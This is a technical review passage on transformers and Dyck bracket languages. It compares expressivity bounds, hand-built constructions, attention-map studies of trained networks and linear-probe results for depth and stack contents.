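| Language | Star-free | AC⁰ | C-RASP | TC⁰ |
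|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with bounded depth | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dyck-1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-2 | no | no | no | yes |

A "yes" means something different in each column. Under "star-free", it means that a masked hard-attention transformer recognizes the language, and under C-RASP, that a causal soft-attention transformer does. AC⁰ is an upper limit for hard attention without masks, and TC⁰ is one for soft attention with about log n bits of precision, so a "yes" in those columns means only that the limit does not exclude the language. Altabaa and colleagues note that soft attention with a fixed number of bits stays within AC⁰, so it cannot recognize even unbounded Dyck-1.

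Yang and Chiang only suspected that C-RASP cannot express Dyck-2. Altabaa and colleagues list this as impossible and do not mark the entry as depending on a conjecture. They also prove that Dyck-(k,D) has a C-RASP program for every k and D.

One such program keeps a separate count for each bracket type at each level of the stack. It adds 1 when a bracket of that type opens at that level and subtracts 1 when one closes there. A wrong close bracket makes one of these counts negative. In `([)]`, the `)` closes level 2, where no round bracket is open, so the count for round brackets at level 2 falls to −1. A final count records whether this has happened at any position. The counts for each type and level are the same kD quantities that Wen and colleagues' network stores as directions. Without a depth limit, the program would need infinitely many of them.

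The two-layer network for unbounded Dyck-k is consistent with the table because its second layer does not average uniformly and the network receives the maximum length as an input.

Even if a network can recognise Dyck-k, it does not follow that networks can recognise every context-free language. The relabelling step in Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem can give several brackets the same symbol, so a recogniser has to search for the brackets that the symbols stand for. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) show that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers about log N times for an input of length N and adds on the order of N⁶ padding symbols (N⁶ is a trillion when N = 100). They also point out that transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise even all regular languages unless TC⁰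 equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal.

### What each construction requires

The constructions for bounded depth have the following requirements:

| Construction | Layers | Numbers per position | Bits per number | Position code | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching depths | 2 to generate, 3 to recognise | order of log k | order of log n | i/n | causal |
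| Matching depths with a start token | 3 to generate, 5 to recognise | order of log k | unlimited | none | causal |
| Crossing out pairs | D to generate, D+1 to recognise | order of log k | order of log n | i/n | both directions |
| Crossing out pairs with a tie rule | D+1 to recognise | independent of n | independent of n | none | strict, both directions |
| Adding opposite vectors | 2 to generate | at least kD | not specified | none | causal |

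The third column shows that uniform attention needs more width. Altabaa and colleagues prove a similar gap for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m. One softmax head solves these tasks with width of order m, but a network with uniform attention and a fixed number of layers needs width that grows almost as fast as 2^m. The bracket networks show the same pattern if k = 2^m. The type codes that the matching head copies then have about m bits, while the sum of opposite vectors needs at least 2^m directions for each depth.

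An existence proof doesn't show which network training will produce. Yang, Chiang and Angluin mention the example of parity, which means deciding whether a string has an odd number of a given symbol. Other researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that compute parity, but in practice transformers fail to learn it. If an impossibility proof rules out a task, however, no trained network that meets the proof's assumptions can do it.

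### What each would leave visible

The constructions are still useful as hypotheses, because each would leave different traces in a trained network. The last two rows of this table use the prefix `([]{()`, whose correct close bracket is `}`. They show which close bracket each network would predict if its last position could not attend to one particular earlier bracket. The block applies only to the second layer in the two causal designs, because blocking attention in the first would also disturb the depth. In the network that crosses out pairs, the block applies in every layer to the token that makes the prediction. Attention is sharp in the first two designs and uniform in the third.

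| | Matching depths | Crossing out pairs | Adding opposite vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | even over the prefix in the first layer, nearly all on the top of the stack in the second | on the nearest unmatched bracket on each side, starting with the innermost pairs | many patterns possible, but equal for open brackets of the same type and depth |
| Depth | a point on a circle after the first layer | no code needed, only a bit that marks matched brackets | part of each bracket's label after the first layer |
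| Stack contents at the last position | type of the top | type of the top | type at every level |
| Blocking the `{` at position 4 | `]` | `)` | no clear choice |
| Blocking the `]` at position 3 | `}` | `}` | tie between `]` and `}` |

With the top of the stack blocked, the network that matches depths instead selects the previous open bracket at depth 2, the `[` at position 2. The network that crosses out pairs selects the next unmatched bracket, the `(` at position 1. In the third network, the sum no longer contains any type at level 2. Because all three fail, the mechanism can be identified from the wrong answers but not from a drop in accuracy.

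Blocking a matched bracket is a better test of cancellation. The third network needs the `]` at position 3 to cancel the `[` before it, but the first two don't use that `]`. These tests need prefixes that end in a close bracket, because after an open bracket the top of the stack is the last position.

A map of the attention weights could also distinguish the two causal designs. In `()(`, the network that matches depths attends to the second `(`. The network that adds opposite vectors has to give both open brackets the same weight if their labels contain only type and depth. Finding a depth code would not distinguish the two designs, because both compute depth in the first layer. A linear classifier could read every depth from the points on the circle, since a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A probe for the brackets below the top of the stack could tell the designs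 apart, because only the third network stores those brackets at the last position.

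## Attention maps of trained models

If a trained transformer finds brackets by matching depths, its second layer should have stack-like attention, with nearly all the weight on the top of the stack. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found this pattern in trained networks before Yao and colleagues published their construction. Wen and colleagues later found that accurate networks usually lack it, but Sharma and colleagues found it in nearly every network they examined. All three groups trained small networks with a causal mask to predict what comes next, but their set-ups differed:

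| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-1 to Dyck-4 | mainly Dyck-(2,4) | Dyck-(20,10) and four harder languages |
| Length of training strings | 2 to 50 | below 28 | 22 to 512 for Dyck-(20,10) |
| Layers and heads | 2 layers, 4 heads | mainly 2 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 1 head |
| Numbers per position | 256 | mainly 50 | 16, 32 or 64 |
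| Position code | none mentioned | position divided by a fixed maximum, or none | learned |
| Measure of the pattern | whether the top of the stack gets the highest weight at every close bracket | inspection of the maps | average weight on the top of the stack |

### Averaging in the first layer

Trained networks seem to average over the prefix in the first layer, as the two causal designs do. Sharma and colleagues describe the first-layer attention in their networks as diffuse, and Wen and colleagues found it close to uniform in their three-layer networks. Such maps are consistent with a counting head, but they don't show which values the head averages.

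Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, also recovered the rest of the computation for a single bracket type. RASP is a family of programming languages, including C-RASP, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The method rewrites a trained network as a very long RASP program, removes the lines that hardly affect the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining weight matrices with simple named operations. Huang and colleagues accept the result if its predictions match the network's at every position in at least 90% of test strings.

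They applied this to small networks with learned position codes, trained on strings of up to 50 tokens to output the set of legal next tokens. For Dyck-(1,4), the resulting program has four lines and only one attention operation, which weights all tokens equally. It returns the fractions of start tokens, open brackets and close brackets in the prefix. A function applied at each position then uses three rules:

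- A bracket may open if the open brackets minus the close brackets come to less than four times the start tokens.
- A bracket may close if there are more open brackets than close brackets.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

All three fractions have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly. After `(()`, for example, the start token makes up 1/4 of the prefix, open brackets 2/4 and close brackets 1/4. The difference between the open and close fractions is 1/4, which is less than four times the start token's fraction, so another bracket may open. The single start token is the unit for measuring depth, as in the proofs.

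The networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 use more complicated versions of the same algorithm, in which attention gives open and close brackets different weights. If the ratio between the weights is fixed, the next step can correct for it. For example, if each close bracket gets twice the weight of an open one, the string is balanced when the close brackets' total weight is twice that of the open brackets.

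The method also has to replace every layer normalisation with a fixed linear map. This replacement failed for the network with a maximum depth of 3 but worked for the other three. So, unlike Yao and colleagues' generator, those three networks do not depend on normalisation to remove the denominator, at least on most strings of up to 150 tokens.

These programs describe unusually successful networks, because Huang and colleagues trained several designs for each task and kept the one that did best on longer strings. The networks handled longer strings for 14 of 17 formal languages. Huang and colleagues obtained programs for 9 of those 14 and for none of the other three. With only one bracket type, the network also has no need to look up a bracket's type, so the programs do not show whether stack-like attention would appear with two or more types.

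### Attention to the top of the stack

Ebrahimi and colleagues had their networks predict the full set of legal next brackets after each token. The query therefore comes from the token just before the bracket to be predicted. If that token is a close bracket, its attention target is the new top of the stack, not the bracket it closes.

They called a string compatible with a stack if, at every close bracket that leaves the stack non-empty, at least one of the four heads in the second layer gives its highest weight to the top of the stack. Their printed code is stricter because it checks a single attention map and requires open brackets to attend to themselves.

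With a start token, all strings were compatible at training lengths, and most longer strings were too. Across lengths from 50 to 100, accuracy and compatibility correlated at about 0.9 or higher. In one example, only the third head followed the stack. In others, attention was almost hard and went to the start token when the stack was empty, as in Yao and colleagues' generator.

It is less clear how the pattern changes with depth. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted compatibility against length but not depth. They did plot accuracy against depth, and it fell from about 94% at depth 10 to 72% at depth 20 in networks with a start token. Longer strings also tend to be deeper, so these plots do not separate the effects of length and depth.

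Sharma and colleagues measured the weight directly. In their Dyck-(20,10) networks with 64 numbers per position, the second layer put on average between 0.98 and 0.997 of its weight on the top of the stack, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention. In the four harder languages, which had up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of up to 18, the average was between 0.983 and 0.990. If the average is 0.98, the top of the stack can have less than half the weight at no more than 4% of the close brackets. The pattern was already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

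Their two descriptions of the target, as the top of the stack and as the matching open bracket, agree only if "matching" refers to the close bracket that comes next. Their accuracy measure, which covers only close brackets at least ten positions from their partners, supports this reading. The token just before such a bracket is always another close bracket, which ends the material nested inside the pair. The model predicts the later bracket from that position, where the top of the stack is the later bracket's partner. Wen and colleagues also mark the last unmatched open bracket as the target, so a difference in targets probably does not explain the disagreement. Their queries include open brackets, which should attend to themselves.

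One of Sharma and colleagues' networks reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. This first layer can't be finding the top of the stack in every string, because its scores depend only on the tokens and positions of the two brackets involved. Consider two prefixes of length 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
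| First prefix | `[` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | position 1 |
| Second prefix | `[` | `]` | `(` | `(` | `)` | position 3 |

Positions 1, 3 and 5 hold the same tokens in both prefixes. A first-layer head at position 5 must therefore rank positions 1 and 3 the same way in both, which is wrong for one of them. Later parts of the network have to resolve such cases, but Sharma and colleagues do not establish how.

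Clear attention patterns can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy Dyck strings token by token. This requires no attention to other positions, because the residual stream already holds the current token. A one-layer network with over 90% accuracy still appeared to attend only to close brackets. In a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to particular bracket types and another to close brackets. Someone who saw only these maps might have inferred that the networks were using a parsing algorithm. Sharma and colleagues therefore also blocked attention to the top of the stack, and accuracy fell sharply.

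### Accurate networks without the pattern

In a counterexample from Ebrahimi and colleagues' own results, networks without a start token had almost no compatible strings on Dyck-2, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where their accuracy was close to perfect. The compatibility measure ignores positions where the stack is empty, so it does not penalise these networks for having no start token to attend to.

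However, compatibility is a strict measure, because a single miss disqualifies the whole string. Suppose a string has 20 close brackets that count toward the measure, and attention finds the right target at each with 80% probability, independently of the others. Only about 1% of such strings would be compatible. The result shows that the networks did not follow the stack throughout a string, but they may have followed it much of the time.

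In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on complete Dyck-(2,4) strings. Wherever the next bracket could either open or close, it opened with a probability of 0.5. All the networks predicted at least 97% of close brackets correctly on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention maps varied with the random starting weights and the position code, and most did not match the stack.

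This accuracy threshold is less demanding than it sounds. In long strings generated this way, five out of eight close brackets directly follow an open bracket, so the last token determines the answer. Guessing between the two types in the remaining cases would bring overall accuracy to about 81%. A network with 97% accuracy could be wrong in 8% of the cases that require looking further back. Sharma and colleagues' measure leaves out these easy cases, and with 20 bracket types a guess is right only 5% of the time.

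When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform, as the balance condition allows, the networks reached over 99% accuracy. A network therefore does not need stack-like attention to predict short Dyck strings well, whatever attention patterns freely trained networks learn.

Wen and colleagues also measured how much the maps differ between networks. They trained networks from 40 sets of random starting weights and compared their second-layer maps on one prefix made up of four nested pairs of square brackets followed by nested round brackets. For each pair of maps, they summed the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. The average was 2.20 with a position code and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights.

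The random maps are a misleading standard because random weights spread attention fairly evenly, which makes the maps similar to one another. Two maps that put all their weight on different targets differ by 2 at each position, or by about 30 over this whole prefix. An average difference of 2.2 is therefore equivalent to complete disagreement at roughly one position. Two networks that both follow the stack could differ by nearly as much at the middle of the prefix, where the stack is empty and the rule has no open bracket to select.

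Larger differences appeared when Wen and colleagues used two or three bracket types, maximum depths of 4 or 8, and two or three layers. On strings of length 19, for which random maps differ by 3.33, they found these averages:

| Networks | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.05 to 0.18 | 7.0 to 9.3 | |
| Three layers | 0.06 to 0.23 | 5.1 to 8.4 | 23.6 to 25.7 |

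The third-layer values are equivalent to complete disagreement at 12 or 13 of the 19 positions. Training on prefixes instead of complete strings also increased the differences in two-layer networks, to 11.92 with a position code and 14.51 without one. Some of these networks attended mostly to the current position and others to the beginning of the string.

These figures show that training produces different maps, but they do not measure how far each map is from the stack-like pattern. Wen and colleagues relied on heatmaps with the top of the stack marked to show that. They do not report the average weight on the top of the stack or the share of networks that had the pattern, so "usually" cannot be turned into a percentage.

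Another experiment replaced the first layer with fixed labels for type and depth, and one version used Yao and colleagues' points on a circle. With a separate coordinate for each combination of type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, but most maps across the experiment were not stack-like. These networks could not have learned the exact pattern, because they must give equal weight to open brackets of the same type and depth. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether ordinary training favours stack-like attention.

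### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The start token is the only factor that clearly affected the pattern in these experiments. Ebrahimi and colleagues' two versions differed only in the start token, and adding it raised compatibility on Dyck-2 at training lengths from almost zero to 100%. This fits the start token's role in the proofs, but Wen and colleagues' networks also had one, so a start token alone is not enough to produce the pattern.

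The number of heads cannot explain why Wen and colleagues disagree with Sharma and colleagues, because both used one head. Having more heads could still have helped in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, where only one of four heads had to find each target and the others could do something else. None of the three groups compared attention maps for different numbers of heads.

Wen and colleagues trained networks with and without the position code that Yao and colleagues propose. The attention maps changed, but neither version usually produced the stack-like pattern. They did not test learned position codes, which Sharma and colleagues used throughout. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention learned vectors only for the tokens. If their networks had no position code, learned codes are not necessary for stack-like attention.

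Wen and colleagues partly tested layer normalisation too, comparing a standard GPT design with a version that normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. The two designs' maps were similarly hard to interpret. The other two groups normalised after adding each block's output and did not vary this, so their choice may have contributed to the pattern.

The percentages aren't comparable because the measures differ too much. Suppose the target gets the most attention at 96% of close brackets, which is compatible with an average weight of 0.98. If the misses are independent, only 36% of strings with 25 close brackets pass Ebrahimi and colleagues' test. But a target with a weight of 0.3 satisfies that test if no other position has more, while it counts as only 0.3 in Sharma and colleagues' average. The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because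 networks with uniform attention fail every version of the test, and an average weight of 0.98 would be obvious in a heatmap.

The number of bracket types is a more promising explanation, because it changes the cost of the alternative. Cancelling matched pairs with uniform attention takes a separate direction for each type at each depth:

| Language | Directions needed | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|
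| Dyck-(2,4), Wen and colleagues | 8 | 50 |
| Dyck-(3,8), Wen and colleagues | 24 | 50 |
| Dyck-(20,10), Sharma and colleagues | 200 | at most 64 |
| Dyck-(40,18), Sharma and colleagues | 720 | 64 |

Wen and colleagues' networks had plenty of dimensions for this solution, but Sharma and colleagues' networks could fit it only by packing the directions at angles of less than 90°, which would cause some interference. Training may have favoured looking up a single bracket because it needs far fewer numbers.

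However, a shortage of room cannot be the only cause, because Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks with a start token followed the stack even though they had enough room. The networks had 256 numbers per position, while Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 brackets reach a depth of at most 25 and so need only 50 directions.

Longer training strings may also favour stack-like attention, because an accurate lookup ignores closed pairs however many there are, while the errors from imprecise cancellation add up. If every closed pair of the same type and depth leaves behind 5% of an open bracket's value, twelve pairs leave 60%, which is still less than the open bracket contributes. The average string in Sharma and colleagues' Dyck-(20,10) training set has about 147 tokens, and 72 such pairs in a string of that length would leave 3.6 times an open bracket's value. Imprecise cancellation therefore causes much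 less error in Wen and colleagues' strings of fewer than 28 brackets.

These studies did not test either explanation directly. Wen and colleagues increased the number of bracket types only from two to three, and Sharma and colleagues never used fewer than 20. Their experiments also differ in string length, positional encoding and normalisation, so comparing their results cannot isolate one cause. Training one architecture on 2 and on 20 bracket types, with strings of the same length, would separate the effect of the number of types from the effects of these other differences.

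## Probes for depth and stack contents

Researchers use probes to find out what a network stores in its residual stream, since attention maps show only where it gets its information. A probe is a small model trained to recover a known quantity from the network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. Bracket languages suit this method because the correct depth and stack are known at every position. In trained transformers, researchers have recovered the type of bracket at the top of the stack almost perfectly, depth less well, and the brackets beneath the top only in part.

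### How a probe works

A linear probe for depth multiplies each number in the vector h_i at position i by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

estimated depth = w · h_i + b

Researchers choose w and b to fit the true depths on one set of strings, then test the probe on other strings. To predict an exact depth rather than an estimate, they train a linear classifier, which computes a score for each possible depth and picks the depth with the highest score. They prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the depth itself. For example, if a vector stored the whole prefix, a large enough probe could count the brackets even if the network never had.

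The usual score for estimates is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean depth)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that always predicts the mean depth of the test positions has an R² of 0, and any probe less accurate than that has a negative R².

A classifier can score well without using the vectors if one depth is much more common than the others. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels. In the prefix `([]{()` the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2, and shuffling them might give 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 1. A probe trained on many such labels can learn only how common each depth is, because the labels are unrelated to the brackets. It does best on new strings by always predicting 2, which is right half the time if those strings have the same mix of depths. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus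 the control probe's, so a real probe with 90% accuracy would have a selectivity of 40 percentage points here.

### Reading counters from one-layer networks

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) probed networks trained on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-k for k = 2, 4 and 6. Shuffle-k is the Shuffle-Dyck language with k types of bracket. Pairs of different types may cross, so checking a string takes a separate counter for each type.

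Tiwari and colleagues trained single-layer transformers to output the set of legal next tokens. The models had four heads, an embedding size of 32, a hidden size of 64 and a causal mask. The researchers collected the layer's output vectors from 10,000 samples of 2 to 50 tokens, using 8,000 samples to train the probes and 2,000 to test them. They trained a separate probe to classify the depth of each counter. The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks.

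Even linear probes did well, and the controls stayed close to chance. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists some of the selectivities and credits them to Tiwari and colleagues. The last two columns follow from the selectivities, because no accuracy can be below 0% or above 100%:

| Language | Counter | Selectivity | Accuracy of the real probe | Accuracy of the control |
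|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the only one | 48.8% | at least 48.8% | at most 51.2% |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7% | at least 68.7% | at most 31.3% |
| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6% | at least 83.6% | at most 16.4% |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8% | at least 85.8% | at most 14.2% |

As a further check, Tiwari and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, to build a network from a known program for Dyck-1. Their probes recovered depth from this network too. This shows the method can find a depth code when one exists.

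Probes can read exact depths even though, without a depth limit, the network only has to distinguish a counter of zero from a positive one. A head that averages over the prefix outputs the depth divided by the position, which is more information than the task needs.

### Why Shuffle-k is easier to read

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the higher scores for Shuffle-k to how often the counters change. The Dyck-1 counter changes at every token, whereas each counter in Shuffle-6 changes about once every six tokens.

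This cannot be the direct reason, because a probe reads each position separately, without the previous value. But counters that change less often also stay lower. In a string of 48 brackets, the Dyck-1 counter can reach 24. If the brackets are divided evenly among six types, each type has eight, and its counter cannot exceed 4. The probe then has to distinguish 5 depths instead of 25, and the most common depth is probably zero, which the network has to recognise anyway.

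The control may not correct for what a probe gains by guessing the most common depth. In Shuffle-6, control accuracy was at most 14.2%. If a counter's depth is mostly between 0 and 4, the most common depth should account for about a fifth of positions or more, and a control trained on shuffled labels could score about 20% or more by always predicting it. The random labels were therefore probably spread evenly over all possible depths, including rare ones. In that case, selectivity does not subtract the gain from guessing. For example, if a counter is at zero in 60% of positions and the random labels cover ten depths, a probe that always predicts zero has an accuracy of 60%, a control accuracy of about 10% and a selectivity of about 50 points, without reading anything from the vector.

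The scores for different k are therefore hard to compare. They are evidence that the networks' vectors contain information about the counters, but not that networks trained on Shuffle-6 represent the counters better than networks trained on Dyck-1.

### Depth in an untrained network

Random labels also cannot show whether training created the information. Testing that requires probing a network before training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) did this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* with Pythia-1B, a 16-layer language model trained on general text and source code. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. At the first checkpoint, when all weights were still random, a linear probe after the second layer predicted depth on Dyck-(2,10) strings with an R² of 0.864.

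The likely reason is that untrained attention is nearly uniform, so each position receives an average of the earlier tokens' vectors, much as in the hand-built counting head. Open and close brackets have different random vectors, so a probe can find a direction that separates their shares of the prefix and subtract one from the other.

By contrast, the R² for the distance back to the top of the stack was only 0.034 before training and rose to 0.684 by the end. To compute this distance, a network has to find the last unclosed bracket, which it can't do by averaging over the prefix. A readable distance is therefore better evidence of learning than readable depth, which can be easy to recover from a network that has learned nothing about brackets.

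A probe's score also doesn't show how much of the vector depends on depth. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures this for a transformer on a Dyck task, with prefixes of 7 to 18 brackets. The number of unmatched open brackets explained at most 42% of the variation in the internal vectors, whereas the full prefix explained about 97%. The 97% is unsurprising, since a network computes its vectors from its input. But if the network had reduced each prefix to its depth, `()(` and `(()`, which both have depth 1, would have had nearly the same vector, and depth would have explained almost as much of the variation as the full prefix did.

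### Probes on Dyck-(20,10)

Sharma and colleagues probed two-layer networks that have to track bracket types as well as depth. They trained two linear probes on the vectors after the second layer, one to predict depth and one to classify the bracket type at the top of the stack. The depth probe was trained with a small penalty on large weights. The data came from 1,000 strings, with up to 128 tokens from each, split 80/20 between training and testing.

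A third probe tested for distances in the parse tree, which shows how the brackets nest. It applied a linear map to the vectors at two positions and compared the distance between the results with the number of steps between the positions in the tree. In `([{}])`, for example, the outer `(` and its partner are two steps apart.

To test the depth and distance probes on unfamiliar data, Sharma and colleagues trained them on strings of at most 64 tokens and tested them on strings of at least 128. In a second test, they trained on strings of depth 4 or less and tested on strings that reached depth 8 or more. For the network with 64 numbers per position, they found:

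| Quantity | Test strings | Correlation | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | like the probe's training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Depth | longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 22.78 |
| Depth | deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 16.14 |
| Tree distance | like the probe's training strings | 0.35 | −0.17 | 1.53 |
| Tree distance | longer | 0.18 | −1.98 | 41.47 |
| Tree distance | deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 | 18.76 |

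These strings were new to the probes but not unusual for the network, which had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens and depths of up to 10. The network's accuracy on distant brackets stayed at or above 99.4% in all three tests. The table therefore shows that the probes, not the network, fail to generalize to these strings.

Sharma and colleagues describe depth and distance as strongly decodable, but their distance probe did worse than always giving the same answer, even on familiar strings. The depth probe's correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.45 when they measured it separately at each relative position in the string. Depth tends to be lower near the ends of a string, so part of the overall correlation may come from position.

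Depth was easier to read in the four harder languages, where they tested only familiar strings:

| Language | R² for depth |
|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.887 |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.846 |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.711 |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.716 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that more bracket types make depth harder to extract, but the lowest R² of the five languages, 0.44, is for Dyck-(20,10), which has only 20 types. The networks for the harder languages were trained on 200,000 strings instead of 10,000, which may have helped.

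R² also depends on the spread of depths, because it measures the probe's errors relative to that spread. An error of 0.60 and an R² of 0.44 imply that the depths of the test positions have a variance of about 1.1. If the variance were 5.3, the same error would give an R² of 0.887. A probe can therefore have a higher R² in a language with a larger maximum depth without being more precise.

### How R² can be negative when the correlation is positive

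Errors in the scale or average level of a probe's estimates lower R² but don't affect correlation. Suppose three positions have depths 4, 5 and 6, and a probe estimates 1, 1.5 and 2. The estimates increase linearly with the depths, so the correlation is 1. The squared errors add up to 9 + 12.25 + 16 = 37.25, and the squared deviations from the mean depth to 2. R² is therefore 1 − 37.25/2, or about −17.6.

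The depth probe was tested under a similar shift. The mean depth was about 1 in the familiar strings and about 5 in the deeper ones, so a probe that had learned the typical depth of the familiar strings could be far off on the deeper ones. Based on the table, the root mean squared error rises from 0.8 levels on familiar strings to 4.0 on deeper strings and 4.8 on longer ones.

The positive correlations are too weak to support Sharma and colleagues' inference that the probe still puts the depths in the right order. Even if the probe's predictions were rescaled and shifted to fit as well as possible, R² couldn't exceed the square of the correlation. That limit is 0.14 for deeper strings and 0.03 for longer ones, which would leave about 86% and 97% of the variation in depth unexplained. On familiar strings, the probe's R² is 0.44, close to the limit of 0.45.

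Sharma and colleagues tried stronger penalties on the probe's weights and restricted the probe to the directions in which the vectors vary most, but no version had a positive R² on longer or deeper strings. With only the top ten directions, R² fell to 0.08 even on familiar strings, so any information the network has about depth is not in those directions.

### What a probe would read from the hand-built code

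The generator that Yao and colleagues built stores depth as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)). A linear probe cannot recover the angle exactly, but it can combine the two coordinates. A simple combination is

sin θ − cos θ = (2d − D − 2) / √(d² + (D + 2 − d)²)

which rises steadily with depth. The following values for D = 3 are our own calculation from their formula and assume that all four depths are equally common:

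| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin θ − cos θ | −1.000 | −0.728 | −0.277 | 0.277 |
| Best estimate from this difference | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.85 | 3.12 |
| Best estimate with a separate weight for each coordinate | 0.03 | 0.93 | 2.05 | 2.98 |

The difference alone gives an R² of 0.978. With separate weights, the best probe is approximately 3.77 sin θ + 0.41 cos θ − 0.38, with an R² of 0.998. Both probes give the right depth after rounding. For D = 10, the limit in Sharma and colleagues' main experiment, the difference alone still gives an R² of 0.99.

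The trained network's 0.44 is far below this, but it doesn't rule out the hand-built design. In that design, the depth must be available after the first layer so that the second layer can use it to find a bracket. Sharma and colleagues' probe reads the vectors after the second layer. The hand-built network keeps its depth code, but a trained network with only 64 numbers per position might overwrite most of it once the search is done. A probe after the first layer would be a more direct test.

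A trained network might also keep its average in the form d_i/i and never recover the depth d_i itself. Huang and colleagues' programs, for instance, compare shares of the prefix directly. A linear probe cannot divide one number by another, so it would have to treat d_i/i as proportional to depth. If most training positions were around 20, the probe might learn to multiply d_i/i by 20, which would correctly estimate a depth of 5 at position 20. At position 200, it would estimate the same depth as 20 × 5/200, or 0.5. This error would produce moderate scores on familiar strings and very poor ones on longer strings, as in the table, though the scores alone can't establish that it is the cause.

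### The top of the stack

The bracket type at the top of the stack is much easier to read. Sharma and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 1.000 on familiar, longer and deeper strings. Accuracy by relative position was close to 100% except at the very end of the strings, where it was 97.1%. In the harder languages, the classifier's accuracy was at least 99.99%.

Sharma and colleagues also replaced an open bracket with one of another type and probed the position where the network predicts the matching close bracket. The classifier always gave the new type. The depth estimates stayed the same, as they should, because depth does not depend on bracket type.

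However, this accuracy adds little to what the network's predictions already show. After the second layer, a transformer applies a linear map to turn each vector into scores for the next token. If the network reliably gives the right close bracket a higher score than the others, that map is a linear classifier for the top of the stack. A network could identify the top of the stack by matching depths, cancelling pairs or using some other method, and the probe would succeed in each case. Testing whether the network uses the information that a probe finds requires interventions.

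### The rest of the stack

Probing for brackets beneath the top of the stack is more revealing, because the network can make its next prediction without them and only the hand-built design that adds opposite vectors keeps them at the last position. The depth and the top are not enough to recover them, since `({` and `[{` have the same depth and top.

Sharma and colleagues probed only the top of the stack, but Ji and colleagues looked further down it in the fully trained Pythia-1B. Using Dyck-(4,16) strings of up to 48 brackets, they trained four linear classifiers on the vectors after the fifth layer, one for each of the four lowest places in the stack as it stood just before the current token. The last column of the next table gives our estimate of the highest accuracy possible if the vectors encoded only the top of the stack. We calculated it from the number of positions at which each place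 was occupied, assuming that the four bracket types are equally likely and independent.

| Place, counted from the bottom | Accuracy | Limit if only the top is readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 53% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 55% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 56% |
| 4 | 50.0% | not calculated |

The lowest bracket, for example, was the only one on the stack in 37% of the positions where it was present. A probe with information about only the top bracket could be right in those positions but would have to guess among four types in the other 63%, for a total accuracy of about 53%. The measured accuracy was 79.4%, so the vectors must contain information about the bottom bracket even when others cover it. Accuracy for the second place on the stack is only slightly above what such a probe could reach, and accuracy for the third is hardly above it at all. These lower scores do not show that the information is absent,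 because a linear probe may miss information that another method would find.

Ji and colleagues also described the stack as a sum of vectors, with one vector for each occupied place and another for the type of bracket in it. This resembles the sum in Wen and colleagues' construction. However, Pythia-1B does not keep the places fully separate. In strings nested up to 15 deep, ten directions captured 95% of the fitted code, whereas fully separating 15 places with four bracket types each would need 60 independent directions. The fit also explained only 8% to 13% of the total variation in the vectors, depending on the layer. Pythia-1B predicts the right close bracket only about 60% of the time on these strings, mostly because it often predicts an open bracket instead.

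Researchers have decoded complete stacks more successfully from recurrent networks. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, recovered up to ten stack elements from networks trained on Dyck-2. But they trained the classifiers together with the networks, which encouraged the networks to store the stack, so they did not test what the networks would have stored otherwise.

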